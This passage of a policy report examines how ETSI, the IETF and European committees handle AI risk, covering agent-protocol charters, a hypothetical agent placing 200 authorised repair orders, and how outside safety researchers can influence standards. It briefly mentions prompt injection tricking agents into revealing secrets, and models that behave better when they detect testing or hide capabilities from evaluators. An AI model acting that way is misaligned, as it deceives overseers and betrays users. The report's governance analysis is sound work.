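A standard that covers only security can still mislead buyers. A hospital manager choosing an AI system may see that it meets a European Standard on securing AI and assume that someone has checked whether its answers are safe. This mistake is easy to make in several European languages, where one word, such as the German *Sicherheit*, means both safety and security. ETSI also has a specification for assessing conformity to EN 304 223, so a seller could show buyers an assessment.

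Some evidence suggests that people read the standard loosely. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, by the consultancy Management Solutions, calls it a "harmonized framework", which readers could mistake for a harmonised standard with legal effect under the AI Act. ETSI's own mapping report describes the earlier specification as intended to help companies conform to "any applicable regulation including the AI Act", which is ambitious for thirteen principles on cyber security.

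Both examples are about legal status, so they don't show a buyer mistaking security for safety. A survey of buyers or a study of purchasing documents would be better evidence. The mistake is still plausible, and the scope clause of EN 304 223 does little to prevent it because it has no footnote like the British one that excluded safety. ETSI could add one in the next edition.

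## How does the IETF handle AI risks that its engineers do not study?

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) deliberately keeps the behaviour of AI models out of its standards. It is working on protocols that AI agents could use to find one another and exchange messages. Its engineers mostly ask whether an outsider could read, forge or redirect those messages, which is close to ETSI's attack-based view of risk. But IETF authors have always had to cover subjects they know little about, and since the 1990s the organisation has set up several ways to get them help.

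### From one person's draft to a standard

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft without going through a national delegation, but it expires after six months unless its author updates it. Each draft carries a notice that readers should cite it only as "work in progress". A draft on AI agents from a large company therefore starts with the same standing as one from a student.

When no working group covers a subject, people who want one can request a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF. The Internet Society's *Birds of a Feather (BoFs)* describes these as meetings to find out whether there is enough clarity and interest to form a group. If there is, the steering group, most of whose members oversee a field such as security or routing, can approve a charter that sets out what the new group may and may not work on. For AI risk, the charter probably matters more than any single draft, because a working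 group doesn't normally publish on a subject that its charter excludes.

The working group adopts drafts and revises them until its chairs judge that it has reached rough consensus. The chairs are supposed to weigh objections by merit rather than number, so one engineer who has found a real flaw can hold up a popular draft. This could help a lone specialist in AI risk, as long as she can describe her concern as a flaw in the protocol. Once the working group reaches consensus, everyone in the IETF gets at least two weeks to comment before the steering group makes the final decision. Any member of the steering group can hold a document back until its authors have dealt with a specific problem.

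### Help from other specialists

| Kind of help | What it involves | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Security section | Authors describe the security risks of their protocol | Yes, for every published document |
| Security directorate | A volunteer specialist reviews the draft | No, but a steering group member can block the draft over the same point |
| Privacy guidance (2013) | Questions for authors about personal data | No |
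| Policy on mass surveillance (2014) | A working group must be able to explain how it considered surveillance | Yes, but without a separate section |
| Human rights guidelines (2017, revised 2024) | Questions about matters such as censorship | No |

Since 1993, every finished document has had to include a section on security, so even an author who knows only email or routing must write something about attacks. But the IETF's 2003 guide to these sections, by Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver, described earlier ones as relatively weak.

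A volunteer from the security directorate reads nearly every draft and gives its authors a second opinion before the steering group decides whether to publish it. Authors may reject the advice, but the steering group's security specialists also see it and can stop publication, so most authors would presumably rather fix a problem than argue with them.

The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term design, published the privacy guidance. The guidance gives authors questions to work through, such as whether an observer could link two messages to the same person. The policy on mass surveillance, which followed Edward Snowden's disclosures, has more force than the guidance. In 2018 the IETF published a new version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The new version encrypts parts of the opening exchange that older versions sent unencrypted. The policy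 probably encouraged this change, although the designers of TLS also had their own reasons for it.

The human rights guidelines come from a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation for research. They suggest, for example, that authors consider whether a protocol would make censorship easier. Research groups can't set rules for the IETF, so an author may ignore the guidelines.

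The effect of these efforts is hard to measure, since an author who expects a tough review may fix a problem beforehand without leaving a record of it. But the IETF has a rule on security and people with the power to enforce it, while it offers only advice on human rights.

AI agents also fit badly with Rescorla and Korver's assumption, in the 2003 guide, that an attacker controls the network but the computers at each end are sound. This assumption works well for a bank's website, but an AI agent may obey an instruction hidden in a web page, or misunderstand its task, and then send harmful requests over a secure connection. An author could follow the guide carefully and never mention this risk. Rescorla and Korver do add that a well-designed protocol can limit the damage when one end has been compromised.

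### What a publisher can tell an AI crawler

In January 2025 the IETF chartered a working group on AI preferences, AIPREF, to help publishers tell AI crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, what they may do with those pages. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025), written by the group's co-chairs, describes the work. The group needs a vocabulary of permitted uses and a way to attach a publisher's choice to a page.

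Suppose a local newspaper wants to appear in search results but doesn't want a search engine to answer readers' questions from its articles, because those readers may never visit the site. It needs a term that separates the two uses. Engineers can easily agree on where in a file the term should go, but it is much harder to decide whether a results page with an AI summary at the top still counts as search, and that decision also involves copyright, advertising and competition.

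In March 2026 Mark Nottingham told the IETF meeting in Shenzhen that the group had removed many of the contentious terms from its vocabulary. He also said that it made progress at its interim meetings but little in between (IETF, 2026). Removing disputed terms may well help the group finish, but if those terms expressed the distinctions that publishers care about most, a newspaper won't be able to use the standard to say what it wants.

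A stated preference also doesn't stop a crawler. An AI company can ignore it unless a law or contract makes it binding, although the newspaper would at least have a record of its objection.

### Side meetings in Montreal and Shenzhen

The work on AI agents began in side meetings, which have no formal standing. Cullen Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg, two engineers with long experience of internet calling, held one in Montreal in November 2025. About 125 people came and about as many joined online, according to Jennings's account in the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). He listed several open questions, including how to control an agent's permissions when it has a person's credentials and how to keep humans involved. He also raised "prompt fatigue", the danger that people asked to confirm too many actions stop reading the requests.

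By January there was a proposed charter for a group called AIPROTO. Raggett (2026) summarised its three planned documents, none of which was specifically about risk: a framework, a protocol for sessions between agents or between agents and tools, and a protocol that lets agents work together.

The IETF held a formal session on the subject, CATALIST, in Shenzhen on 18 March 2026. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026) explains that the session was meant to coordinate the various efforts, not to form a group. Jennings's slides for the session, *AI Protocols* (2026), proposed four topics: invoking services, sessions, keeping a human in the loop, and tightly limited access tokens, which are temporary credentials that let a program do certain things on someone's behalf. The last two topics would restrict what an agent can do, so the proponents had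 thought about control, even if they hadn't studied how models misbehave.

The next day about 40 people in Shenzhen and 60 online attended a side meeting on agent security. Its organiser, Chunchi Peter Liu of Huawei, sent the results to six IETF mailing lists as Liu (2026), *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. He listed as one gap that network experts in general are "not able to perform threat modelling", the systematic search for ways someone could attack a system. This is one organiser's summary, and it doesn't describe the IETF's security specialists, who do such work regularly.

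The people at the meeting agreed that network experts would collect examples of how companies use agents, and that the participants would then derive security requirements from those examples. They also agreed to keep taking in useful input from outside communities, but the plan gave no more specific role to people who study the behaviour of AI models.

They disagreed about where to continue the discussion. Seven or eight people wanted a dedicated mailing list on AI security, possibly called AISEC, because they found the existing list on agents too crowded and broad. About two preferred to stay on that list and add a "security" tag to their messages. The organisers asked the steering group, but it is unclear whether the group ever answered. In October 2026, a draft that Liu had co-written still gave a template's dummy address as the place to discuss it, which is weak evidence that the dedicated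 list did not exist.

IETF participants confirm consensus on mailing lists. A specialist in AI security who wanted to follow the subject in March would have had to read at least the lists on agents, authorisation and workload identity.

### The votes in Vienna

Three of the five BoFs at the July 2026 meeting in Vienna were about agents, according to an overview by the IETF (2026). DAWN dealt with how agents find each other. Another BoF explored gateways through which an organisation's agents would send all their messages, and where the organisation could apply its policies. The organisers of that BoF did not intend to form a working group. The third, agentproto, continued the work from Montreal and Shenzhen.

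The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) set out a proposed charter that explicitly excluded standards for agents' behaviour, decision-making and planning, as well as "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from making things up. The charter did allow work on protocols that could limit the effects of a model's mistakes by asking the user for confirmation.

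The chairs asked the room for a show of hands on several questions. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) records these results, among others:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
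| Should the IETF form a group with a charter based on this one? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

On scope, 124 people said it was not correct, but only 56 declined to support forming a group (51 against and 5 with no opinion). If everyone who answered the question on scope also answered the one on forming a group, at least 68 people wanted the group but thought its scope was wrong (124 − 56). Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete".

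Most of the recorded comments on the vote on scope were about matters such as the meaning of "agent", the need for a framework, and whether "session" was the right word, so it would be a mistake to treat the vote as a protest against leaving out behaviour. Altanai Bisht is the only person in the minutes who objected directly to the exclusion. She did not expect the group to solve deepfakes, but thought a protocol should provide audit signals to help applications detect misuse.

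The minutes are a draft, and the names and affiliations in them are provisional. Orie Steele, one of the chairs, used an AI agent to compile the minutes from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides.

### How the discovery group got its charter

Participants in the discovery session two days earlier had a similar argument. Proponents of the discovery work wanted to leave trust for later. Muhammad Usama Sardar objected that some agents discovered across the internet might be malicious, so trust should be part of the work. Another participant wanted the group to cover what an agent does after it is found. Rescorla, co-author of the 2003 security guide, complained that the group had "no plan to solve anything difficult". Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that Éric Vyncke, the steering group member responsible, was unsure at the end whether the group would get a charter.

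In August, after the steering group had reviewed several drafts, Roman Danyliw blocked a version in which the group would only "consider" keeping information confidential and protecting it from alteration, according to the ballot record in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). Danyliw, who had previously overseen security work on the steering group, asked, "does that mean they can be ignored?" Seven of the steering group's 14 members had not yet recorded a position.

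By 22 October the steering group had approved the charter, also titled *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). It requires the working group to protect discovery information from alteration, and one experienced reviewer had evidently helped turn this from a vague promise into a duty. That sentence no longer mentions confidentiality, presumably because the final text covers only public information.

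The review didn't widen the scope, though. The charter leaves out identity management, methods for evaluating trust, and all communication after the initial discovery. If a malicious agent publishes accurate contact details, a client can use the new protocol to find it and confirm that nobody changed the details in transit. A later charter may cover trust.

The discovery charter also lists AGENTPROTO among other working groups, so the IETF had probably chartered that group by October or expected to do so soon. A separate group, WIMSE, which works on how programs prove their identity, took up a draft on managing AI agents' identities. After the November meeting in San Francisco, the consultant Heather Flanagan tried to sort out this and other proposals on authorising agents. Flanagan (2026) noted in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that two independent teams had called their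 proposals AAuth. Plenty of people are clearly willing to work on identifying agents and deciding what they may do.

### An authorised agent that orders 200 repairs

Suppose a housing association has an agent that can order repairs costing up to €500 each. One night a faulty sensor system sends it 200 boiler warnings. Without checking them, the agent orders 200 repairs from a plumbing company at €450 each, or €90,000 in total. The company's agent immediately starts buying parts. Nobody has attacked either system, and every order is within the limit.

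*Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an October draft from Huawei and a Chinese standards institute, describes the checks these agents would go through. To obtain a credential, the housing association's agent may first have to prove that it runs on trusted hardware, list the models and data it was built from, and show whom it acts for. It then registers so that others can find it. When it orders a repair, a "master agent" at the plumbing company checks its credentials and uses a separate program to confirm that it may make the request, and all 200 orders would pass these checks.

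The same draft handles attacks more convincingly. It recommends that agents never have direct access to passwords and other secrets, because an attacker could use prompt injection to trick an agent into revealing them. A trusted component gives the agent a temporary token instead.

Ni and colleagues also want the issuer to be able to revoke an agent's credentials, for example when a security compromise is detected, when the agent is retired as planned, or when its keys change. Their examples don't include a burst of strange but authorised orders, although an issuer could add that. None of the draft's section headings concerns an authorised agent that does harm, or a failure that passes from one agent to another. The draft doesn't have a separate security section yet. Adding one would be easy because the whole draft is about security, and it would be a natural place to describe these risks.

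Many agents already use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to their tools and Agent2Agent (A2A) to connect to other agents. In *AIPF*, an individual draft from July, Sarker (2026) finds that neither protocol defines a delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically, which would be a signed record of who passed authority to whom. With such a record, the parts supplier could confirm that its order began with the housing association, but it would still have no reason to suspect that the association didn't need the parts.

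The closest match to the boiler problem comes from an engineer working largely outside the working groups. *AGTP* (Hood, 2026) proposes a protocol with enforceable budgets, points where an operator can observe an agent, and a command to suspend a session. An overnight budget of €5,000 would have stopped the agent after 11 repairs. A later version, *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026), argues that HTTP, the protocol of the web, lacks the means of observation and identification that agents need. Hood submitted it outside the IETF's consensus process, so it shows that an engineer can write such controls into a protocol, but not that the IETF supports them.

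Engineers have thought about failures that spread, but mostly as a reliability problem. In Vienna, two speakers from Huawei's Canadian company wanted sessions to isolate faults, limit their "blast radii" and detect endless loops. These measures would help if the plumbing company's agent crashed or kept repeating an order. But the housing association's agent works as designed while acting on false information, and it passes the consequences on to the next company.

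### Should a protocol body care how agents behave?

A protocol carries a message whether or not the decision behind it is good. A request for 200 boiler repairs might look like a mistake but be just what the tenants need after a hard frost. Email standards don't cover whether a message is true, and few people would want network engineers to decide that. Models also change every few months, while a successful protocol can last for decades, so a rule based on how today's agents fail would soon be out of date.

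The IETF also has good practical reasons to keep its remit narrow and not define acceptable behaviour for AI agents. Vyncke insisted in Vienna that the discovery group should not try to "boil the ocean", and a group that takes on every problem with agents may well finish nothing. Brian Trammell described agents as just programs talking to each other, and wanted the smallest set of new features that would make the work useful. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco expected the rules on what an agent may do to come from the OAuth group, whose protocol already lets people give one application limited access to another.

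Those reasons for ignoring behaviour are weaker when engineers are deciding what a protocol can carry. Email is a warning, because its original 1982 protocol gave the receiver no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Engineers have since added several checks, but they had to make them work with the huge number of servers already in use, and forged email is still common.

The morning after the boiler orders, the housing association would want to find out what happened. Each company would have its own log, but the logs would be hard to combine unless the messages carried a common identifier for the original task. Trammell pointed out that companies already pass such identifiers between programs, but that this works in closed systems and not in open ones.

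Naveed Ihsanullah argued in Vienna that audit is only worth building if people can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. He said the credentials from WIMSE and OAuth serve an agent while it runs but don't establish a lasting owner. He had asked the discovery group a similar question two days before. Each group could leave accountability to the other or to a third. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the IETF and the web standards body W3C than one might expect. That is efficient, but it also means that a subject one body leaves out may not be covered anywhere else.

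Stopping the orders is harder than logging them. The association can revoke its own agent's access at eight in the morning, but by then the plumbing company's agent has bought parts from a supplier. The agents have to pass a cancellation down the same chain as the orders, and they need an agreed message for it. Pamela Dingle said at the agentproto session that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

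The proposed agentproto charter reflects part of this reasoning, since it lets a protocol request the user's confirmation. But if the association's manager had to approve 200 orders one at a time, she would probably stop reading after the first dozen. A single request to approve €90,000 would get her attention, but an agent can only send one if somebody keeps a running total. An engineer who had never studied how agents fail might think a limit on each order was enough.

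*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) makes a broader case for such controls. It recommends tracing agents' identities and actions over time and across systems, and letting owners withdraw an agent's authorisation because of its behaviour. The paper draws on interviews and workshops and doesn't test whether these measures prevent harm. Microsoft funded it, and Saadé manages AI security products at Cisco, so both companies may benefit if customers want more of these controls.

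More logging also reduces privacy. An identifier that follows a tenant's request through three companies reveals little about her if she needs a boiler repaired, but if she is searching for a psychiatrist, it could let all three companies link her to that search. The IETF's privacy guidance was written for this kind of problem, but it is only advisory, which matters more if a new protocol will record what people ask their agents to do.

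In November the IETF held a BoF on auditing, called AUDIT. The agenda included talks on privacy and on how logging differs from auditing, followed by a discussion of a possible charter. It is unclear whether a working group will follow, but at least some engineers now regard recording an agent's actions as a separate problem.

Designing these controls too early could also be a mistake. Stephen Farrell warned in Vienna that the authorisation information passing between agents was very complicated, and that nobody had shown it could be handled safely. He suggested waiting until others had a working example before deciding which gaps to fill. Jennings, who supports the work, also doubted that reasonable security was possible today for some of the proposed uses.

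Waiting also has a drawback, because companies are already using MCP and A2A. Both projects are at the Linux Foundation, and Santosh Pallagatti asked why their developers would rebuild them on a new IETF protocol. According to the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the proponents hoped to coordinate through people who belong to both communities, and someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter. If those developers don't adopt the result, the housing association won't benefit from even an excellent IETF method for cancelling orders.

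Sardar suggested another approach, in which a research group would explore the subject first and then send the IETF specific engineering problems. He said he was discussing this with the chair of the Internet Research Task Force. People who study AI behaviour could use such a group to explain, for instance, why a spending limit needs to cover a whole night's orders, but like the human rights group, it could not make protocol authors listen.

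## How do outside safety researchers get a say?

Suppose a researcher at a public university in Lyon has found that some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. She wants prEN 18228, the European draft on AI risk management, to require companies to check for this. She has several ways to press for it in JTC 21, or for something similar in SC 42, but none gives her a vote of her own, and the most influential take years.

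| Route | What it allows | Vote | Cost | Possible funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat through a mirror committee | Propose text, help settle the national position, join working groups | A share in her country's | A membership fee unless waived, and often hundreds of hours a year | Employer, StandICT.eu grant |
| Liaison organisation | Contribute text and comments | None | Staff time and travel | The organisation's own grants |
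| Annex III organisation | Join any European committee, comment, submit a formal opinion | None | Staff and experts for several years | EU grants, philanthropy |
| Editor's post | Hold the draft and propose how to resolve comments | None | Up to a full-time job | Usually the employer |
| Public enquiry | Comment through the national body | None | Time to read the draft and write comments | Usually none |
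| Government AI safety institute | Advise the national body, publish methods that drafters can use | None of its own | Staff time | Government |

An outside safety researcher could post an Internet-Draft at the IETF for free, but IETF standards don't cover how models behave. ETSI would expect the researcher's university to join and pay a fee.

### Joining through a national body

In France she would apply to AFNOR, the national standards body. According to the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), a survey that 14 governments answered, France waives the fee for public universities and research bodies, trade unions, consumer associations, approved environmental groups and companies with fewer than 250 employees. If she worked for a small safety non-profit, it might qualify under the rule for small companies, but the French answer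 doesn't mention non-profits in general.

Other governments reported offering less. Three said they gave financial support to consumer representatives, and two said they gave it to trade unions. One planned to spend €400,000 a year on an office for consumer participation. None described a scheme for AI safety researchers, but the survey covered all standards work and didn't ask about them.

### Sixteen interviews with drafters

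The fee is a small part of the cost of taking part, Gornet (2025) found in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris. She joined AFNOR in January 2023 and that June began attending meetings of JTC 21's Working Group 4, which covers foundational and societal aspects. Between April and October 2024, she and a colleague interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts for half an hour to three hours each. The experts came from large technology firms, small companies, universities, research institutes, consumer groups and public authorities. Six had backgrounds in computer science, five in standards procedure, and five in other fields such as law or in representing interest groups.

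Sixteen people are too few to show how common an experience is. But the sample includes both industry experts and their critics, and Gornet had watched some of the meetings herself.

One interviewee spent 300 hours a year on a single working group, about a day a week. Another warned newcomers to expect a cycle of at least three years. At that rate, one standard could take 900 hours, more than half a year of full-time work. People who tried to follow both JTC 21 and SC 42 could spend up to 11 hours a week in meetings, and some had joined two online meetings at once, on two computers.

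The timetable can make this harder. ETUC reports that the editor's revised draft on logging, transparency and human oversight circulated in December 2025, and that experts had until 4 January to ask for changes to be reconsidered. A company with several people on the draft could split the reading, but the Lyon researcher would have had to do it alone over Christmas.

Experts from large firms told Gornet that standards work was part of their job, and many had colleagues or a manager already on the committee. Academics usually worked alone and got no extra money from their universities. Standards are also anonymous, so the work adds nothing to their publication lists, and some thought it put their careers at risk. *Generative AI and international standardization* describes a similar imbalance in skill, in which full-time standards experts know the procedures best and so find it easier to advance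 their employers' aims.

The academic habit of citing sources can even hurt a proposal. One interviewee cited sources for every proposal until a colleague warned that opponents would search them for anything unclear and use it to discredit the text. The Lyon researcher might therefore do better to write a short requirement in the committee's own style and share her paper with anyone who asks, rather than attach her experiments.

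Joining, on the other hand, is fairly easy. One interviewee estimated that about fifteen people were really active across all of JTC 21's working groups, and national bodies were so short of experts that they turned almost nobody away. "I don't know who is competent or not," one expert said. Another had heard of people joining a group on natural language processing to find out what natural language processing was. Because of this shortage, a safety researcher who does the reading may soon know the draft better than most people in the meeting.

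Several computer scientists felt out of place because they were used to technical problems and found themselves in arguments about strategy and the meaning of words. To one, it felt like walking into a parliament. Civil society groups coped by concentrating on a few drafts, including the one on risk management, and by forming alliances with academics and small firms. A member of one group described the strategy as "contribute, contribute, contribute".

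Those alliances might not hold for the Lyon researcher's proposal. Computer scientists, mostly from universities, wanted standards to be as technically detailed as possible, to close loopholes. Some civil society experts thought standards should require companies to be open instead of settling questions about rights. Industry experts wanted companies to set their own risk thresholds. The computer scientists would probably like a requirement to test for a specific behaviour, but a rights advocate might prefer a duty to publish test results.

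Industry experts defended their own role much as the European Commission does, and some people from outside industry agreed. One interviewee also said that less technically competent civil society members slowed the work down. That may well be true, but the same interviews include accounts of companies slowing it down on purpose.

### The people who stayed away

Gornet interviewed people who had joined, while *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, also includes the views of people who had not. Galvagna analysed the proposed AI Act, interviewed experts, most of whom sat on JTC 21's working groups, and held workshops and polls with civil society organisations, some of which had no experience of standards.

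Most of the experts described barriers that prevent civil society from participating meaningfully, including the time it takes, the opaque and complicated process, and the dominance of industry. Galvagna acknowledges that this evidence is limited. She interviewed few people, partly because JTC 21's members are hard to identify, and few people at the civil society workshop knew enough about standards or AI to contribute confidently. These limits weaken the study but also illustrate the problem, since the workshop participants came from organisations with relevant expertise and an interest in the law.

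She proposed that the EU extend the list of Annex III organisations, give more StandICT.eu grants to people from civil society, and pay for a central hub to help newcomers. She doubted this would be enough, because more participants would not give a standards committee the authority to settle legal and political questions.

The EU has not extended the funding as she suggested. EISMEA, the EU agency that awards grants to Annex III organisations, reserved its 2026 call for the same four bodies. Training has improved a little. According to ETUC, AFNOR is using EU money to develop training materials for current and prospective JTC 21 members, and has asked people what obstacles they faced.

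### Paying for a researcher's time

StandICT.eu is the obvious source of funding for an academic. It gives grants to individual experts through open calls, with money from the European Commission's Horizon Europe research programme (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2023, *Following the Fellows*). But the grants cover all digital standards, not just AI. Gornet's interviewees said that only a few dozen people receive one, and that assessors who may not know how the committees work often turn down well-established experts. One recipient still welcomed the money as a modest help. A researcher may not get a grant the next time she applies, so she can't plan three years of work around it.

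Philanthropic funding gives outside experts another way to take part. The European AI & Society Fund gave ANEC, the Annex III organisation for consumers, €118,800 for its work on AI standards, according to the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. The plan includes having AI technologists comment on drafts and advise ANEC. The fund also paid for a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, who met in Brussels in April 2025 and received training, according to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*.

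This could suit the Lyon researcher better than applying alone. ANEC's experts already include academics, among them a professor of ageing who takes part in JTC 21's Working Group 1. But at an assumed €60 an hour, 900 hours would cost €54,000 before travel, so the entire grant would pay for only about two people to see a standard through. She would also have to persuade ANEC that models that detect when they are being tested are a consumer problem.

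### The right to an opinion

Annex III organisations have more rights than other outsiders. CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, says they can observe any technical committee, join any working group as experts and see the working documents. They can also comment at the public enquiry and again at the formal vote.

The consumer, environmental and trade union organisations can submit an opinion at both stages. They have had this right since January 2017, according to CEN and CENELEC. National bodies can read the opinion while voting is open, so an unfavourable one affects the result only if it persuades countries to vote differently.

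In the same slides, ETUC called the right "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and said it made very little use of it. ETUC would like more influence, so it has a reason to stress the weakness. But it made this complaint to the organisations that grant the right, and its limited use of the right suggests that the complaint is sincere.

The slides also show that ETUC has the equivalent of only 3.6 full-time staff to oversee all its standards work. Its 14 to 17 experts active in committees cover subjects as different as hairdressers' gloves and wind turbines. It joins a project only if the standard directly affects workers, an expert is available, and it can afford to take part for several years. To influence a vote, it would have to lobby national bodies, and it doesn't have an expert in each of the 34 countries. ETUC argued that a company selling a product gets a return on the money it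 spends on standards, while a trade union has to find the money elsewhere.

ETUC was happier with its automatic right to join technical committees, which ISO doesn't offer. A safety researcher working through ANEC or ETUC could therefore have a say in JTC 21's text but would need another route into SC 42.

### Liaison status and the editor's post

Organisations outside the Annex III group can apply for liaison status. ETUC reports that in early 2026 JTC 21 granted it to COBALT, an EU research project on cyber security certification. The Lyon researcher could also apply if she had a project with several partners, but the project would lose its place if it ended before the standard was finished.

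An editor has far more influence. Gornet heard that people with no background in AI or standards sometimes become editors or convenors quickly, simply by showing interest. This is a strange way to fill the most important job on a text, but it favours people who volunteer. SaferAI's role in leading prEN 18228 shows that a safety non-profit can get such a post.

An editor who puts her own research into the draft still needs the working group's agreement and must deal fairly with objections to it. Some groups send their editors dozens of comments and several contributions a week, so somebody with one free day a week couldn't do the job properly.

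### Comments at public enquiry

The enquiry is the easiest route for a researcher with a few days to spare, because she doesn't have to join the national body. But ETUC warns that some countries close their consultations before the overall deadline.

The Lyon researcher's comment would be one of many. JTC 21's draft on quality management received 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, and the group set aside five days in London for requests to reconsider the editor's answers. A member of the working group would probably have to argue for her comment there, so it helps to know one.

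Those comments mattered more than usual because the committee had to rework the draft. Too few countries were in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population.

### Proposals that changed a text, or failed to

There are very few documented cases of a committee changing a risk clause in response to an outsider's proposal, or rejecting such a proposal. The best example of a rejection comes from Gornet's interview with an academic, who presented a proposal to JTC 21 and saw seven people object within ten seconds. They came from seven countries, but all worked for the same company under the same team leader. The account doesn't include what the proposal was about, so readers can't judge whether the objections were reasonable.

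It also closely resembles a story an anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people who had the same line manager. Both accounts may come from the same person, so it is safer to count them as one case. Other interviewees told Gornet that they had seen similar behaviour.

A proposal can also fail without anyone rejecting it. One interviewee described how an opponent can spend three hours on a paragraph, meeting after meeting, until the other experts give up and leave. In a milder case, JTC 21 set aside contributions from unnamed authors to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish prEN 18228 sooner.

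Contested proposals sometimes succeed. When JTC 21 first discussed standards on ethics, one interviewee recalled, some members objected that the subject was "too normative". According to ETUC, a standard on the competence of AI ethicists has since passed its public enquiry, with comments. Another interviewee told Gornet that industry had at first opposed a broad standard on trustworthy AI, and that the European Commission's support helped get it started. Outsiders may have more success with an ally in the Commission than with a good argument alone.

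The British government added the category of "affected entities" to its AI security code after its consultation. This is the clearest example of comments changing a text, though it happened outside the committees.

Outsiders may have an effect even though few cases are known. James Gealy of SaferAI has presumably changed a good deal of prEN 18228, but the minutes are closed, so the public can't see which proposals were accepted or refused.

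### Expertise from AI safety institutes

Governments employ their own safety researchers, which could solve the problem of money. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that these institutes should help write standards because they have technical staff, work together across borders and can bring together domestic companies and researchers. Unlike ISO and IEC, they don't depend on selling standards, so they could help make the standards free.

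Fort compares three groups of countries that might do the work.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
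| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

These ratings are Fort's judgements, and the low score for SC 42's expertise matches what many people told Roberts and Ziosi. The first row is the hardest to accept, because a safety threshold determines how much danger other people must live with. It therefore needs legitimacy more than most standards do, yet Fort assigns it to the group with the least legitimacy. Fort reasons that like-minded countries can agree on a threshold. They probably can, but countries outside the group would bear some of the risk without having a say.

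In August 2024 Fort described the institutes' part in standards work as "fairly limited". In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards. In February 2026 the centre launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. SC 42's proposal on testing language models also cites the institutes' joint testing exercises. So far the institutes seem to have had more influence through published methods than through people on committees.

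Fort notes that people often treat the European Commission's AI Office as an institute, and the office already has staff in JTC 21. According to the Commission, seven of its officials are registered there as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. One of Gornet's interviewees found them "concerned about taking position". If the Lyon researcher worked for the AI Office, she might be able to attend every meeting but not be allowed to draft her clause.

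An institute's priorities also change with its government. The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names when they were renamed. A researcher who relied on an institute to put forward her proposal could lose its support if the government turned to other issues.

### A code written by appointed experts

The AI Act provides for a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission had one drafted without waiting for a standards committee. Its AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers on AI and its dangers, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* groups the AI Office with CEN and CENELEC because, in its analysis, codes and standards both turn abstract legal duties into detailed instructions.

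| | prEN 18228 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the drafting | Project leaders working with experts whom national bodies appointed | Independent chairs and vice-chairs whom the AI Office appointed |
| Who can contribute | Committee members, then anyone at public enquiry | Nearly 1,000 registered participants |
| Time | April 2024 to a forecast March 2027 | September 2024 to July 2025 |
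| Access to drafts | National bodies sell them, though many allow free reading during the enquiry | Free online |
| Who approves the text | National bodies by vote, then the Commission | The Commission and EU governments assess it |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it | A way for model providers to show compliance |

The code was finished in less than a year, about ten weeks after its May 2025 deadline. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, because the code applies to a small number of companies, while prEN 18228 has to work for products as different as exam software and medical devices. The code's appointed chairs also didn't need agreement from 34 countries.

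Appointing experts brought in the knowledge that the committees struggle to recruit. The code's safety and security chapter lists loss of control over a model among the risks that companies must assess. It also requires them to test in ways that make a model less likely to deceive its evaluators, for example by hiding what it can do. That is close to what the Lyon researcher wants, and she could have argued for it by registering as a participant and commenting on a draft.

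Her influence would still have depended on the chairs, who decided what to do with the comments. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which civil society groups criticised as privileged access. The code leaves each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as prEN 18228 does, so having safety researchers in charge doesn't necessarily produce a fixed limit.

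The code's legal effect is weaker too. A provider can use the code to show that it meets its duties, as *It's complicated* (2025) explains, but the code carries no presumption of conformity. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

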